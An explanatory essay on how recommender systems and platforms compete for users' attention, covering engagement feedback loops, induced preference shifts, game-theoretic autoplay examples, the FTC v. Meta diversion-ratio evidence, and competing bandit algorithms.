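# How machine learning systems compete for human attention across platforms

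## What does it mean for algorithms to compete for attention?

The attention economy is a market in which firms compete for people's limited time and attention, usually to sell advertising. Social feeds and video apps compete through recommender systems, which learn to predict what a person will respond to and choose or rank what that person sees. Chatbots compete for the same time by writing replies instead of ranking posts. Saying that algorithms compete is shorthand for firms competing and leaving a large share of the decisions to software that keeps learning from its users.

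Herbert Simon described the scarcity of attention in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), before these algorithms existed. He used the example of a pair of rabbits that his neighbours had bought and that soon bred. Rabbits eat lettuce, so a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Similarly, information consumes the attention of its recipients, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. *Economics of Information Overload* (Conversable Economist, 2015) reprints passages in which Simon invited friends to work out what the New York Times cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The total alarmed them, but they did not cancel their subscriptions. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) highlights another of Simon's cases, a foreign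 ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought faster printers, apparently without considering whether its officials could read any faster.

Simon concluded that an information system reduces the demands on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A recommender system meets that condition because it holds back nearly everything it could show, which helps anyone facing millions of videos. But Simon wanted the filter to save people time, and the owner of a feed usually earns more when people spend longer on it.

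Free platforms turn people's time into money through advertising. Their advertising revenue is the time people spend multiplied by the number of ads per minute and the average price of an ad. The amount of advertising relative to other content is called the ad load, and it is the main thing users put up with in exchange for free access. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which $63.06 billion came from advertising, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Q3 Revenue Rises 26% To USD 64.6 Billion* (2026). Ad impressions rose 10% from a year earlier and the average price per ad rose 14%, which together account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue. The number of daily users grew only 3%, so the average user saw roughly 7% more ads. Longer sessions or a heavier ad load could explain that increase, but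 the published totals do not separate the two. Meta credits its AI investments with "stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization", but does not break down how much each contributed.

### How a recommender system learns

The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes recommendation as a loop that runs from user to data, from data to model, and from the model back to the user. On a video app, one turn of the loop goes like this:

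1. The model estimates how likely a given person is to click each candidate video, watch it to the end, like it or comment on it.
2. The app combines these estimates into a score and shows the videos that score highest.
3. The app logs what the person does. Engagement is the usual name for such measured behaviour (watch time, clicks, likes, comments) when it serves as a training signal.
4. A training run adjusts the model so that its estimates fit the new log more closely, and the next turn starts from the adjusted model.

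The speed of the loop varies. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a schedule that turns the past 24 hours of impressions and clicks into training samples at midnight. It also describes online learning, which updates the model far more often and picks up a person's latest interests, but breaks more easily and slows the development of new models. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video and live-streaming company, uses the faster method for its live-stream advertising. *TAGR* (2026) reports that the system trains continually on streaming logs and serves more than 400 million daily users.

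The log is lopsided because people can react only to what the previous model showed them. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, had this problem with its related-items feature. According to *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017), engineers deployed a first ranking model and some months later trained another with the same features on newer data, but the new model could not beat the old one. The engineers suspected that this was because the newer log covered only items that the old model had ranked high, while the new model had to rank all the candidates. So they set aside a small share of traffic for random results, and models trained on this much smaller log did better. Machine learning researchers call this the choice between exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) and exploitation (choosing what looks best now).

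None of this requires anyone's tastes to change. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) follows repeated rounds of recommendation in which popular items crowd out the rest and users' recorded tastes drift. The paper stresses that the drift is in the system's representation of a person, whose actual tastes may stay the same. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) likewise distinguishes loops that come from unbalanced data from those that come from people changing.

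An app can change what people want. Suppose it shows some clips about sports betting to a viewer who likes football. After a few weeks she has a new interest in betting and watches such clips to the end. The next training run correctly raises the estimates for betting clips, and the app shows her more of them. Every prediction may be accurate, yet the data on what she watches partly reflect the app's influence on her. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) traces the problem to the way preferences and behaviour affect each other, and warns that this can turn into a runaway loop.

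It is hard to tell how strong this effect is on real platforms, because nobody can observe the tastes a viewer would have developed with a different feed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tries to estimate them with a model of how preferences evolve. It predicts the tastes a person would have had under a set of "safe" shifts, and checks whether the items a recommender leads the person to pick would still appeal to someone with those tastes. The method is not meant to keep people's tastes fixed, so somebody has to decide which changes count as safe, and that can't be determined from logs.

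Viewers may also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyses a model in which people who know that content shifts their opinions consume less of it, limiting the shift while still getting some benefit from the platform. The result is mathematical, with numerical illustrations, and does not show whether actual viewers have that much discipline.

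### Who the players are

The four kinds of player are platforms, advertisers, creators and audience members. A user counts as a creator when posting and as an audience member when watching or reading.

| Player | Chooses | Wants | Can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ranking, features such as autoplay, ad load, payments to creators | Revenue, and so time and return visits | Behaviour on its own service; little of what people do elsewhere or how they feel afterwards |
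| Creator | Topic, quality, format, where to post | Reach, income, influence | Own views and earnings, other creators' public posts; only fragments of the ranking rule |
| Audience member | Which app to open, what to watch, when to stop | Entertainment, information, company | The items on the screen; not the ones that the platform held back |
| Advertiser | Where to spend and how much to bid | Sales or awareness | Prices, clicks, some purchases |

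*Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets* (Zhu, Cheung and Xie, 2025) models part of this competition as a sequence of rounds. Each creator posts an item, which costs more to produce the higher its quality, and the platform sets how visible each item is. Audience members choose an item to try, influenced by its visibility and current popularity, then decide whether to take it based on its quality. The creators and the platform observe the resulting popularity and adjust quality and visibility for the next round. Limited attention plays the role that prices play in other markets. The model has only one platform and no advertisers, so it describes the market inside an app but doesn't cover rivalry between apps.

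Zhu and colleagues interpret quality as the probability that someone who tries an item goes on to take it, which a platform can measure. User welfare, meaning how well off users are in their own judgment, is much harder to measure. *MTRec* (2025) raises this problem for a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, whose existing model learned from clicks, even though someone can click on a video and regret it. *MTRec* added a training term meant to bring the model closer to what viewers really value, and average viewing time rose by about 7%. The paper presents the rise as proof of better recommendations. It may be a sign of them, but viewing time, like clicks, measures engagement, and a more compulsive feed would also raise it.

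Platforms could ask people to rate content, and many used to. *Recognising the importance of preference change* notes that the industry has largely dropped ratings because they predict behaviour less well. That is a sensible reason for a firm that earns its money from behaviour, but it isn't evidence that ratings were a worse guide to people's welfare.

### Strategy and blind adaptation

Managers can study a rival, guess its next move and plan against it, while a recommender system only adjusts numbers to fit a log. The feed on X, formerly Twitter, combines managers' decisions with a model's predictions. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, discusses the weights in a ranking formula that Twitter published in 2023. At face value, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author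 answered for 75. A model supplied the probability of each action.

In an invented example, a pleasant post has a 10% chance of a like, weighted at 0.5, and a 0.1% chance of a reply, weighted at 27. It scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 27, or about 0.08. A provocative post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 27, or 0.28, so it ranks far above the pleasant one. A model learns the probabilities, but someone decided that a reply should count 54 times as much as a like.

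X released new code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the system now relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, instead of features that engineers designed by hand. The final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities, according to xAI's *x-algorithm*, the documentation of that code. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI doubts that releasing some of the code brings much clarity, partly because the role of the Grok model in the ranking is uncertain.

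Competition can affect both a platform's managers and its model. If another app launches a better feed, X's managers can read about it and respond. A model that learns from X's own logs would detect only that some people come less often or scroll past more. It would then shift towards whatever still holds the attention of those who remain, without anyone having to intend this.

### Two apps and 120 minutes

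Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

An invented example shows how it works. A viewer has 120 minutes in the evening and divides them between two video apps. Each app can keep a plain feed, which stops after every video, or adopt autoplay, which starts the next one unasked. If both make the same choice, each gets 60 minutes. If only one adopts autoplay, it draws 80 minutes and leaves 40 to the other. Autoplay costs an app the equivalent of 5 minutes. The payoffs, with app A's first, are then:

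| | App B keeps a plain feed | App B adopts autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| App A keeps a plain feed | 60 / 60 | 40 / 75 |
| App A adopts autoplay | 75 / 40 | 55 / 55 |

A does better with autoplay whether B stays plain (75 against 60) or adopts autoplay too (55 against 40). The same holds for B, so both adopt it and end up with 55 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had stayed plain. Two autoplay feeds are an equilibrium because an app that switched back alone would lose 15, whereas two plain feeds are not, since either app could gain 15 by adopting autoplay. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Autoplay brings an app 20 extra minutes whatever its rival does, so both would adopt it at any cost below 20.

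Two firms that look only at their own numbers reach the same outcome as two that work through the table. Suppose A tries autoplay, sees its viewing rise from 60 to 75, and keeps it. B's viewing falls to 40. B then tries autoplay too, sees its viewing rise to 55, and keeps it.

The example assumes that total viewing time is fixed, so autoplay only moves minutes between the apps. If autoplay on both apps stretched the evening to 150 minutes, each app would earn 75 minus 5, or 70, and the firms would have no dilemma. The extra half hour would come out of the viewer's sleep or whatever else she had planned. The table doesn't include her welfare, so the equilibrium is the same whether she finds autoplay convenient or hates it, as long as her minutes move in the same way.

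She is also multi-homing, which means she divides her time among several platforms. A single-homing viewer would spend all 120 minutes on one app. Apps compete for a multi-homing viewer's next few minutes every evening, and a small feature can decide which app gets them. They compete for a single-homing viewer mainly when she chooses an app, which is rare, so the winner can show her a worse feed or more ads for a while without losing her. Advertisers can reach the multi-homing viewer through either app, but they can reach the single-homing viewer only through the app she uses, which gives that app more power to set its ad prices.

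Network effects, in which a service's value to one person changes because other people use it, often keep people where they are. A messaging app becomes more useful as friends join. Viewers come to a video app for its creators, and creators come for the viewers. Economists call a market two-sided when a platform connects two such groups. Learning may add another network effect if a larger audience produces a larger log of behavior that improves predictions for everyone. The example includes none of these effects, since its apps differ only in autoplay. A viewer whose friends all post on app A would probably not spend half her evening on B just because the two feeds work equally well.

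The example leaves open most of what matters about real apps. It assumes that the minutes one app loses go to the other, but they might go to television or sleep, and finding out takes experiments. It gives each firm a single decision, though firms also choose how their systems learn and how much they explore, and those systems then retrain on whichever users they have won. Creators would start making videos that suit autoplay, and viewers might switch it off, deliberately steer the feed, or send an AI agent that doesn't respond to it. The example also doesn't show whether competition would push the apps towards better videos or just towards features that are harder to stop using. A reader can check its four-cell table by hand, but not the behaviour of millions of people and several learning systems that all adapt at once.

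## Do platforms really take attention from one another?

In the autoplay example, every minute one app lost went to the other. Economists test assumptions like this with the diversion ratio, the share of the time taken away from one app that goes to a given alternative. If a viewer spends 20 fewer minutes on app A and 5 of them go to app B, the diversion ratio from A to B is 25%. The other 75% goes to everything else she does, including sleep and housework. The autoplay example assumed a ratio of 100%, which real apps are unlikely to reach.

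Much of the public evidence on real apps comes from an antitrust case. At the end of 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now called Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC accused the company of buying up threats to its monopoly in "personal social networking", a market that the FTC said contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time, and that counting them brings its share below monopoly level. The court therefore had to decide whether people treat apps for keeping up with friends and apps for watching strangers' videos as alternatives.

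Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, ending what the Associated Press (2026) called an "existential challenge" to the company. Meta could have had to spin off Instagram and WhatsApp. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) relies largely on Meta's own data and on experts who testified for Meta, because the FTC offered no measurements of how much people substitute one app for another.

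### How the apps came to look alike

In January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends, according to figures the District Court cites. Most of the rest went to Reels, Meta's name for short videos that strangers post and an algorithm recommends. Reels accounted for most of the time Americans spent on Instagram and were the most used part of Facebook. In the two years to January 2025, friends' share of viewing time fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram, while Reels' share more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

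Boasberg gives several reasons for this. Faster and cheaper mobile data let people watch video anywhere, and better recommender systems could pick from millions of videos instead of a few hundred friends' posts. Many users' friend lists had filled up with people they no longer cared about. People also moved their sharing into private messages, so the apps had fewer posts to show. One internal Instagram document read, "We are running out of [friends and family] inventory". TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, built its whole app around recommended video. Meta responded by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

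TikTok has added messaging, contact imports and a tab for friends' videos, where its users spend only about 1% of their time. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Meta's Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". Creators often post the same clip to all three.

People can switch more easily between similar products, but similarity alone doesn't show how much time they move from one to another. Meta's spending is better evidence, at least of what its managers believed. The company spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and gave up short-term advertising revenue because Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of its apps. In 2021, its analysts had estimated that TikTok was reducing active users' time by 4–7% on Facebook and 4–5% on Instagram. For Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok, the estimate was 17–26%.

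That last range may be too high, since people who were already tired of Facebook were probably more likely to try TikTok. A similar problem affects Meta's panel of almost 50,000 users, whose phones the company tracked for eighteen weeks. When these people spent less time on Facebook or Instagram, YouTube gained the most time of any app, followed by TikTok. But someone who is ill for a week may watch more YouTube and use Instagram less without either app having drawn her away from the other. It takes an experiment to tell whether one app took time from another or something else changed the use of both.

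### Paying people to use Facebook less

Boasberg considered the best evidence in the case to be an experiment by John List, a University of Chicago economist who testified for Meta. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. All nine authors, including List, worked for Meta in the case, but they state that Meta did not finance the paper.

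The researchers recruited American adults in May 2023 with advertisements that did not mention Facebook, Instagram or cutting down on their use. Participants had to do most of their Facebook or Instagram browsing on an Android phone that nobody else used, and to spend at least 15 minutes a day on Facebook or 10 on Instagram. They received $5 for installing an app that logged their minutes on every other app, and another $10 once the researchers had matched them to Meta's records. The Facebook experiment had 3,500 participants and the Instagram experiment 2,768. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned half the participants to a treatment group and the rest to a control group.

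For four weeks from 4 June, people in the treatment group earned $4 for each hour they cut from their use of the app in question, up to $125 a week. Their baseline was their average daily use in the heaviest of the previous four weeks, rounded up to the next quarter of an hour. Someone who had averaged 35 minutes a day that week got a baseline of 45 minutes, and earned $7 a week by coming down to 30. The control group received a fixed $15, $20 or $25 a week, depending on how much they had used the app before.

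Giving up $4 to spend an hour on Facebook is much like paying $4 for it, so the payments worked as a price. Because the baseline was generous, some people were paid without cutting back, but every further hour still cost them the same. Payments depended on Meta's logs, which cover all devices, so nobody could earn money by moving their Facebook use to a laptop.

Over the last three weeks, the treatment group in the Facebook experiment spent 56 fewer minutes a day on Facebook than the control group. In the Instagram experiment, the difference was 35 minutes a day. Both figures are weighted to make the sample resemble Meta's users. Goodman and colleagues calculated each diversion ratio by dividing the extra minutes spent on an alternative by the minutes withdrawn. YouTube gained 4.7 minutes in the Facebook experiment, so its diversion ratio was 4.7 divided by 56, or about 8%.

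| Where the time went | Time withdrawn from Facebook | Time withdrawn from Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 5% | 13% |
| Snapchat | 1% | 2% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
| Web browser | 10% | 18% |
| All other apps | 18% | 5% |

The apps in the FTC's proposed market received little of this time. Instagram and Snapchat together received 6% of the time people stopped spending on Facebook, and Facebook and Snapchat together received 16% of the time people stopped spending on Instagram. In each case, YouTube alone received more of the time than the pair did.

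Some of these percentages are rough. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 58% for the share of Facebook time that went off the phone, and about zero to 59% for Instagram. In the Facebook experiment, the results for YouTube, Instagram and TikTok are too close to rank with confidence. The paper calls time off the phone "offline", but the researchers calculated it as whatever remained of the day after phone use, so it includes television and laptop use, even when someone replaced Facebook with YouTube on a television.

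Which apps count as close substitutes for Facebook also depends on how substitution is measured. Games took up more of the time freed from Facebook than any other group of apps, but participants in that experiment were already playing for about 75 minutes a day. An activity that fills much of someone's day will tend to absorb much of any time she frees up. Relative to earlier use, time on Instagram rose the most, by about 40%, followed by TikTok at 27%, YouTube at 21% and games at 11%.

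List made a similar correction for the court by dividing each app's share of the freed time by its previous share of the person's time. A result above 1 means that people turned to the app more than expected from their habits. For people leaving Facebook, the District Court reports results of 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. For people leaving Instagram, the results for TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat were all between 2.1 and 2.7.

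These corrected figures give the FTC a little more support than the raw ones, since Instagram ranks first among Facebook's substitutes. They don't support a market definition that includes Snapchat but excludes TikTok. The raw ratios are a better guide to how much time a platform could gain from a rival's troubles, while the corrected ones better indicate which apps people see as similar.

Goodman and colleagues explain the results with economist Gary Becker's 1965 theory of time use. In their version, the full price of an hour on an app is any money it costs, plus the annoyance of its ads, plus the value of what the user could otherwise have done with the hour. For most free apps, the value of the time is the main part. When Facebook's full price rises and a person uses it less, she has more free time, and each free hour becomes worth a little less to her. That favours other activities that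 mostly take time rather than money. On this account, YouTube, a puzzle game and cooking dinner can all be substitutes for Facebook, even though they are very different activities.

In the model, the value of a person's time does not change if she can always trade an hour of leisure for an hour of work at the same wage. The claim that time costs matter is based on the pattern of substitution, particularly the large percentage increases for TikTok and YouTube, and not on any measurement of what an hour was worth to anyone. A simpler explanation for those two increases is that the apps resemble Facebook and Instagram, as the court found.

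The researchers could not track rival apps on iPhones. In a pilot, iPhone and Android users cut their Facebook and Instagram time by similar amounts, but this does not show that they would spend the freed time in the same way. Without the weighting, the diversion ratio from Instagram to Facebook would have been 21% instead of 13%, because the sample contained too many people who used both apps. People who already use two apps shift time between them more readily than people who would have to start using a new one.

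Guy Aridor ran a smaller experiment, published in 2025 as *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, in which he blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones. According to Goodman and colleagues, the block lasted a week, the 366 participants were students, and the estimates are relatively noisy. The estimates still suggest that participants shifted a lot of time to Facebook and offline activities. Aridor and Meta's experts both found large shifts of time away from apps altogether, which is somewhat reassuring because Aridor blocked the app completely while Meta's experts let people use it at a price.

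### When an app disappears for everyone

Outages and bans act on whole populations. Nobody has to recruit volunteers, and the affected users can't have chosen to leave. The District Court considered four of these natural experiments:

| Event | Duration | Effect on other apps |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 | 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| TikTok ban in India, from 2020 | Nine months of data | Time on Facebook rose over 60%; time on Instagram rose 150% |
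| Meta outage, October 2021 | Several hours | TikTok gained most, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| TikTok shutdown in the US, January 2025 | About half a day | Time on Instagram rose 58–72%; time on Facebook rose 10–12% |

The Indian ban is the only one that lasted long enough for people to form new habits. Usage might have risen without the ban, so List compared India with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries whose earlier usage had followed the same path as India's. Nine months into the ban, time on Facebook in the synthetic control had not changed, and time on Instagram had risen by only about 25%, which suggests that the ban had a large effect. Some of that effect may be due to Reels, which Meta added to Instagram in 2020, if it spread faster in India than in the comparison countries. The ban makes this more likely because it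 removed the product that Reels was copying.

The American shutdown is better evidence about today's apps, but it was over within a day. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram, which its head, Adam Mosseri, described in court as "jaw dropping". YouTube's analysts looked at people who tried to open TikTok, found it down and opened something else within five minutes. Leaving aside the web browser, these people spent the most time on Facebook, then Instagram, then YouTube. If TikTok were purely an entertainment app, as the FTC maintained, YouTube should have come first.

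Boasberg also reports that Facebook received the largest share of the time TikTok's users had to spare, ahead of Instagram. This is hard to reconcile with the percentage increases. A 10–12% rise on Facebook would add more minutes than a 58–72% rise on Instagram only if Americans normally spent roughly five to seven times as long on Facebook. The figures may come from different measurements. Use of both platforms clearly rose, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

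None of these events yields a full diversion ratio. For India, the court gives the increase on Meta's apps but not how many minutes TikTok lost. For the Meta outage, it gives each app's share of the total increase on other apps, which leaves out people who stopped using their phones. These shares can therefore show that TikTok gained more than Snapchat, but not whether the two together gained half of the time Meta's apps lost or a twentieth of it.

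Bans and outages also differ from payments because a person's friends lose access to the app too. A participant whom List paid to avoid Facebook could move to Snapchat, but her friends were still on Facebook. If Facebook vanished for everybody, some of those friends would move to Snapchat too, making it more useful to her. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues compared the two situations for TikTok in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025). According to Goodman and colleagues' summary, a collective ban raised people's valuations of other social apps more than the deactivation of their own account alone did. An app may therefore look like a better substitute when everyone leaves a platform than when one person does.

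This matters for the FTC's case because if Meta let Facebook get worse, it would get worse for all its users at once. That is closer to a collective removal than to List's experiment, which paid a few thousand scattered people, so the experiment may understate how much time would go to apps that depend on friends, especially Snapchat. Snapchat gained little from the Meta outage, which also affected everyone at once, but a few hours is hardly enough time for a group of friends to settle on a new app.

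### What the FTC disputes

A court in a monopoly case needs to know whether enough people would switch, not just whether some do. It usually asks whether a single firm controlling all the products in a proposed market could profit from raising the price by a small but significant amount, often 5%. If enough customers would leave to make the increase unprofitable, the market is too narrow. For free apps, the equivalent is making them about 5% worse than they would be with competition, for instance by showing more ads. Boasberg conceded that no evidence in the case tested this directly. Outages remove a product instead of making it slightly worse, List's payments lasted only four weeks, and the evidence from India came from a different country. He still found the evidence consistent, and concluded that Meta would not have spent billions on copying TikTok if it had been safe from competition.

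The FTC made several objections, mostly through its economic expert, Scott Hemphill. Boasberg doubted Hemphill's impartiality because Hemphill had urged the FTC to bring such a case before it hired him, but still answered the objections on their merits. He did not discuss any other witness's credibility, although List was testifying for the company that benefited from his results.

The oldest objection is the Cellophane fallacy, named after a 1956 Supreme Court case about the packaging material. A monopolist raises its price until further increases would drive too many customers away. At that price, customers will consider even poor alternatives, so a study of their behaviour will find plenty of apparent competition. The fallacy is to mistake this for real competition. Similarly, if Meta had already made its apps worse than a competitive market would allow, some people might be moving to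 TikTok only for that reason.

The District Court gave these answers:

- The fallacy does not apply to people who come to Meta's apps when TikTok or YouTube is down. If Meta's apps really were too full of ads, fewer people would come.
- It does not apply to outages of Meta's own apps either, since an outage removes the product whatever its price.
- Ads have too little effect on people to distort the results much. Facebook users who saw no ads at all spent only 7% more time there, while Meta estimated that TikTok cut the Facebook time of its adopters by 17–26%.
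- The fallacy is a danger only if Meta is a monopolist, which the FTC had not shown.

The last of these looks circular, because the FTC's complaint was that substitution data can make a monopolist look like an ordinary competitor, and the court dismissed that complaint partly because Meta did not look like a monopolist. The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), filed in the appeal, criticizes this part of the ruling. It also reinterprets the figure on ads, arguing that if people barely react to ads, Meta lost little by showing them, which fits a firm with monopoly power at least as well as a firm without it.

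The economists have a point about market power, but their objection is weaker against the claim that platforms take time from one another. If a user leaves Facebook for TikTok because Facebook has too many ads, TikTok has still gained time that Facebook lost. The evidence from TikTok's shutdowns in India and the United States also does not depend on Meta's ad load in the way the FTC feared.

The FTC also argued that Meta competes in two separate markets. It compared Meta to a town's only supermarket when it starts selling pet food. The supermarket competes with pet shops, but it still dominates groceries because nobody can buy the week's groceries at a pet shop. Similarly, Reels might compete with TikTok while friends' posts have no substitute.

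Boasberg replied that people were leaving Facebook and Instagram for TikTok before Reels existed, so they must have been giving up something else. When Meta introduced Reels to some Instagram users and not to others, those who had it spent less time on their main feed and slightly less on Stories, the posts that disappear after a day. Recommended video clearly takes time from friends' posts, but it may not meet the same need. Someone could watch so many cooking clips that she no longer sees her cousin's photographs, and still have nowhere else to see them. Time data can't show whether video replaces friends' posts or only distracts people from them, and the pet food argument depends on that difference.

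The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that Meta's market power had been "on full display for everyone to see in 2020". Boasberg had required proof of a monopoly at the time of the trial, though he allowed that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2020, or when Facebook made its purchases. The FTC wants the appeals court to look at the time it sued instead, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026) also wants the judgment set aside, and objects to the decisive weight the court gave to Meta's diversion experiments.

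Meta answered the FTC's appeal in August by arguing that competition from TikTok and YouTube means it "has no monopoly" today (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta on 27 August, when the court had not yet scheduled oral argument. On 6 October the FTC was still pressing to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

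If the appeal judges decide that 2020 is the right date, the legal result could change, because the figures on Reels and the American shutdown would become much less relevant to Meta's liability. Those figures would still be the best description of how people divide their time now.

### Why the contest is not zero-sum

A contest is zero-sum if one side can gain only what the other loses. A day has 24 hours, so time is zero-sum across everything a person does. But one platform can gain time without another losing it, because platforms can also take time from sleep, work, conversation and boredom.

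In the payment experiment, people who cut back on Facebook moved about 19% of that time to Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube and TikTok. People who cut back on Instagram moved about 45% to Facebook, Snapchat, YouTube and TikTok. If an improved app drew time from the same activities in the same proportions, ten more minutes a day on Facebook would include about two from these four rivals, four from games, browsing and other apps, and four from time off the phone. That is a big assumption, because the experiment measured large cuts in use, and a better feed may draw people from different activities than those they turn to when somebody pays them to leave.

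Even rough proportions change the result of the autoplay example in the previous section. There, an app that adopted autoplay gained 20 minutes, all from its rival, at a cost worth 5 minutes. If only 19% of the gain comes from the rival, each app that adopts autoplay still gains 20 minutes but takes only about 4 from the other. If both adopt it, each ends up with about 60 + 20 − 4 − 5 = 71 minutes, compared with 60 if neither does. With a diversion ratio of 45%, each would end up with 66. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma only if the ratio is above 75%, because the minutes each app loses to its rival's autoplay, plus the cost, then exceed the 20 minutes it gains.

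Below that level, two competing platforms can both profit from features that hold people longer, and neither has a reason to want an agreement to limit them. In the 19% case, the viewer's total time on the two apps rises from 120 minutes to about 152. Whether the extra 32 minutes leave her worse off depends on what she would have done with them otherwise. Neither Meta's logs nor the monitoring app recorded what people did after they put the phone down.

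## Does competition make platforms choose better learning algorithms?

In the autoplay example, each firm chose a single feature. Firms also choose how their recommender systems learn. This choice is harder because an app that explores, by trying out a new kind of video, will bore some viewers, who may open another app. A monopolist can bore a few people with little risk of losing them, but a firm with a close rival may explore too little. Competition could therefore leave everyone with worse recommendations in the long run, even though it gives firms a reason to avoid each bad one now.

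### Bandit algorithms

Computer scientists study this problem with bandit algorithms, which learn which option is best by trying options and seeing the rewards. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. For a video app, each machine is a kind of clip, and a payout is a viewer liking the clip.

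Suppose an app has shown cooking clips to ten viewers, six of whom liked them, and a travel clip to one viewer, who didn't. What happens next depends on the algorithm:

- A greedy algorithm shows whatever looks best on the evidence so far. It stays with cooking, and unless cooking starts to do much worse, the app never finds out whether that one travel viewer was typical.
- An epsilon-greedy algorithm does the same most of the time but picks at random in a fixed share of cases, say 5%. The app will learn about travel clips, but it goes on spending 5% of its recommendations on random picks long after it knows the answer.
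- Thompson sampling picks each option with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. Travel clips get a fair number of tries at first, because one viewer is little evidence, and fewer if the bad results continue.

If 80% of viewers would like travel clips and only 60% would like cooking clips, the greedy app loses 20 likes in every 100 recommendations by showing cooking, possibly forever. Researchers call the loss relative to always choosing the best option "regret."

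Competition complicates the choice because users bring a platform both revenue and, through their reactions, the data it learns from. A platform that explores makes its service slightly worse in the short term. If users leave as a result, the platform also loses their data, learns more slowly than its rival and falls further behind. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Competing Bandits*, call this a "death spiral" and ask which algorithms firms would choose if they knew it could happen.

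### Users who care only about the next recommendation

In a model by Aridor and colleagues, two firms face the same bandit problem. Each commits to an algorithm before the first user arrives and wants the largest possible share of users. Users arrive one at a time, pick a firm, get one recommendation that they either like or dislike, and never return. Only the firm they picked sees the result. The algorithms do not react to the rival. The researchers consider this realistic because even simple bandit algorithms take a lot of engineering and a competitor's exploration is hard to observe.

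In the theoretical part of the paper, each user knows both algorithms and how many people came before her, but not how those people fared. She picks the firm whose next recommendation she is more likely to enjoy. Under these assumptions, the only equilibrium is for both firms to be greedy. The proof has two main steps:

1. Suppose firm A is greedy and firm B behaves in the same way until its algorithm is due to explore. The greedy choice has the highest expected reward by definition, so B's next recommendation is now worse in expectation than A's, and the next user goes to A.
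2. A learns from her and becomes better, or at least no worse. B has learned nothing, so it looks the same as before to the following user, who also picks A. So does everyone after her.

B therefore loses all later users because of an experiment it never gets to run. If users break ties in favour of one firm, they can end up even worse off, because that firm can keep them all with an algorithm that never learns and sticks with whatever looked best at the start.

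Real users don't calculate expected rewards, and they don't all leave an app over a tiny difference in quality. Aridor and colleagues account for this by letting a small share of users choose a firm at random, so an exploring firm always receives some data. A sufficiently better algorithm then eventually wins every user who isn't choosing at random. This is a demanding condition, because the algorithm's expected regret per recommendation must be less than half its rival's even when it has learned from far fewer users. A firm can also win the market without a better algorithm, by copying its rival's exploring algorithm and mixing in some greedy choices. The copy typically learns more slowly but looks slightly better to each new user. If users instead respond gradually to differences in quality, a better algorithm wins under a weaker condition.

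The paper's simulations use less sophisticated users, who look only at each firm's reputation, meaning the average reward of its last 100 users. There are 10 options and 2,000 users, and each firm first gets some practice users who cannot go elsewhere. In one type of problem, where the options differ widely in quality, a firm using Thompson sampling won 31% of users against a greedy rival when each firm had 20 practice users, and 72% when each had 250. After the shorter practice, one firm usually began winning all the remaining users early on. The last time two successive users chose different firms was, on average, around user 68.

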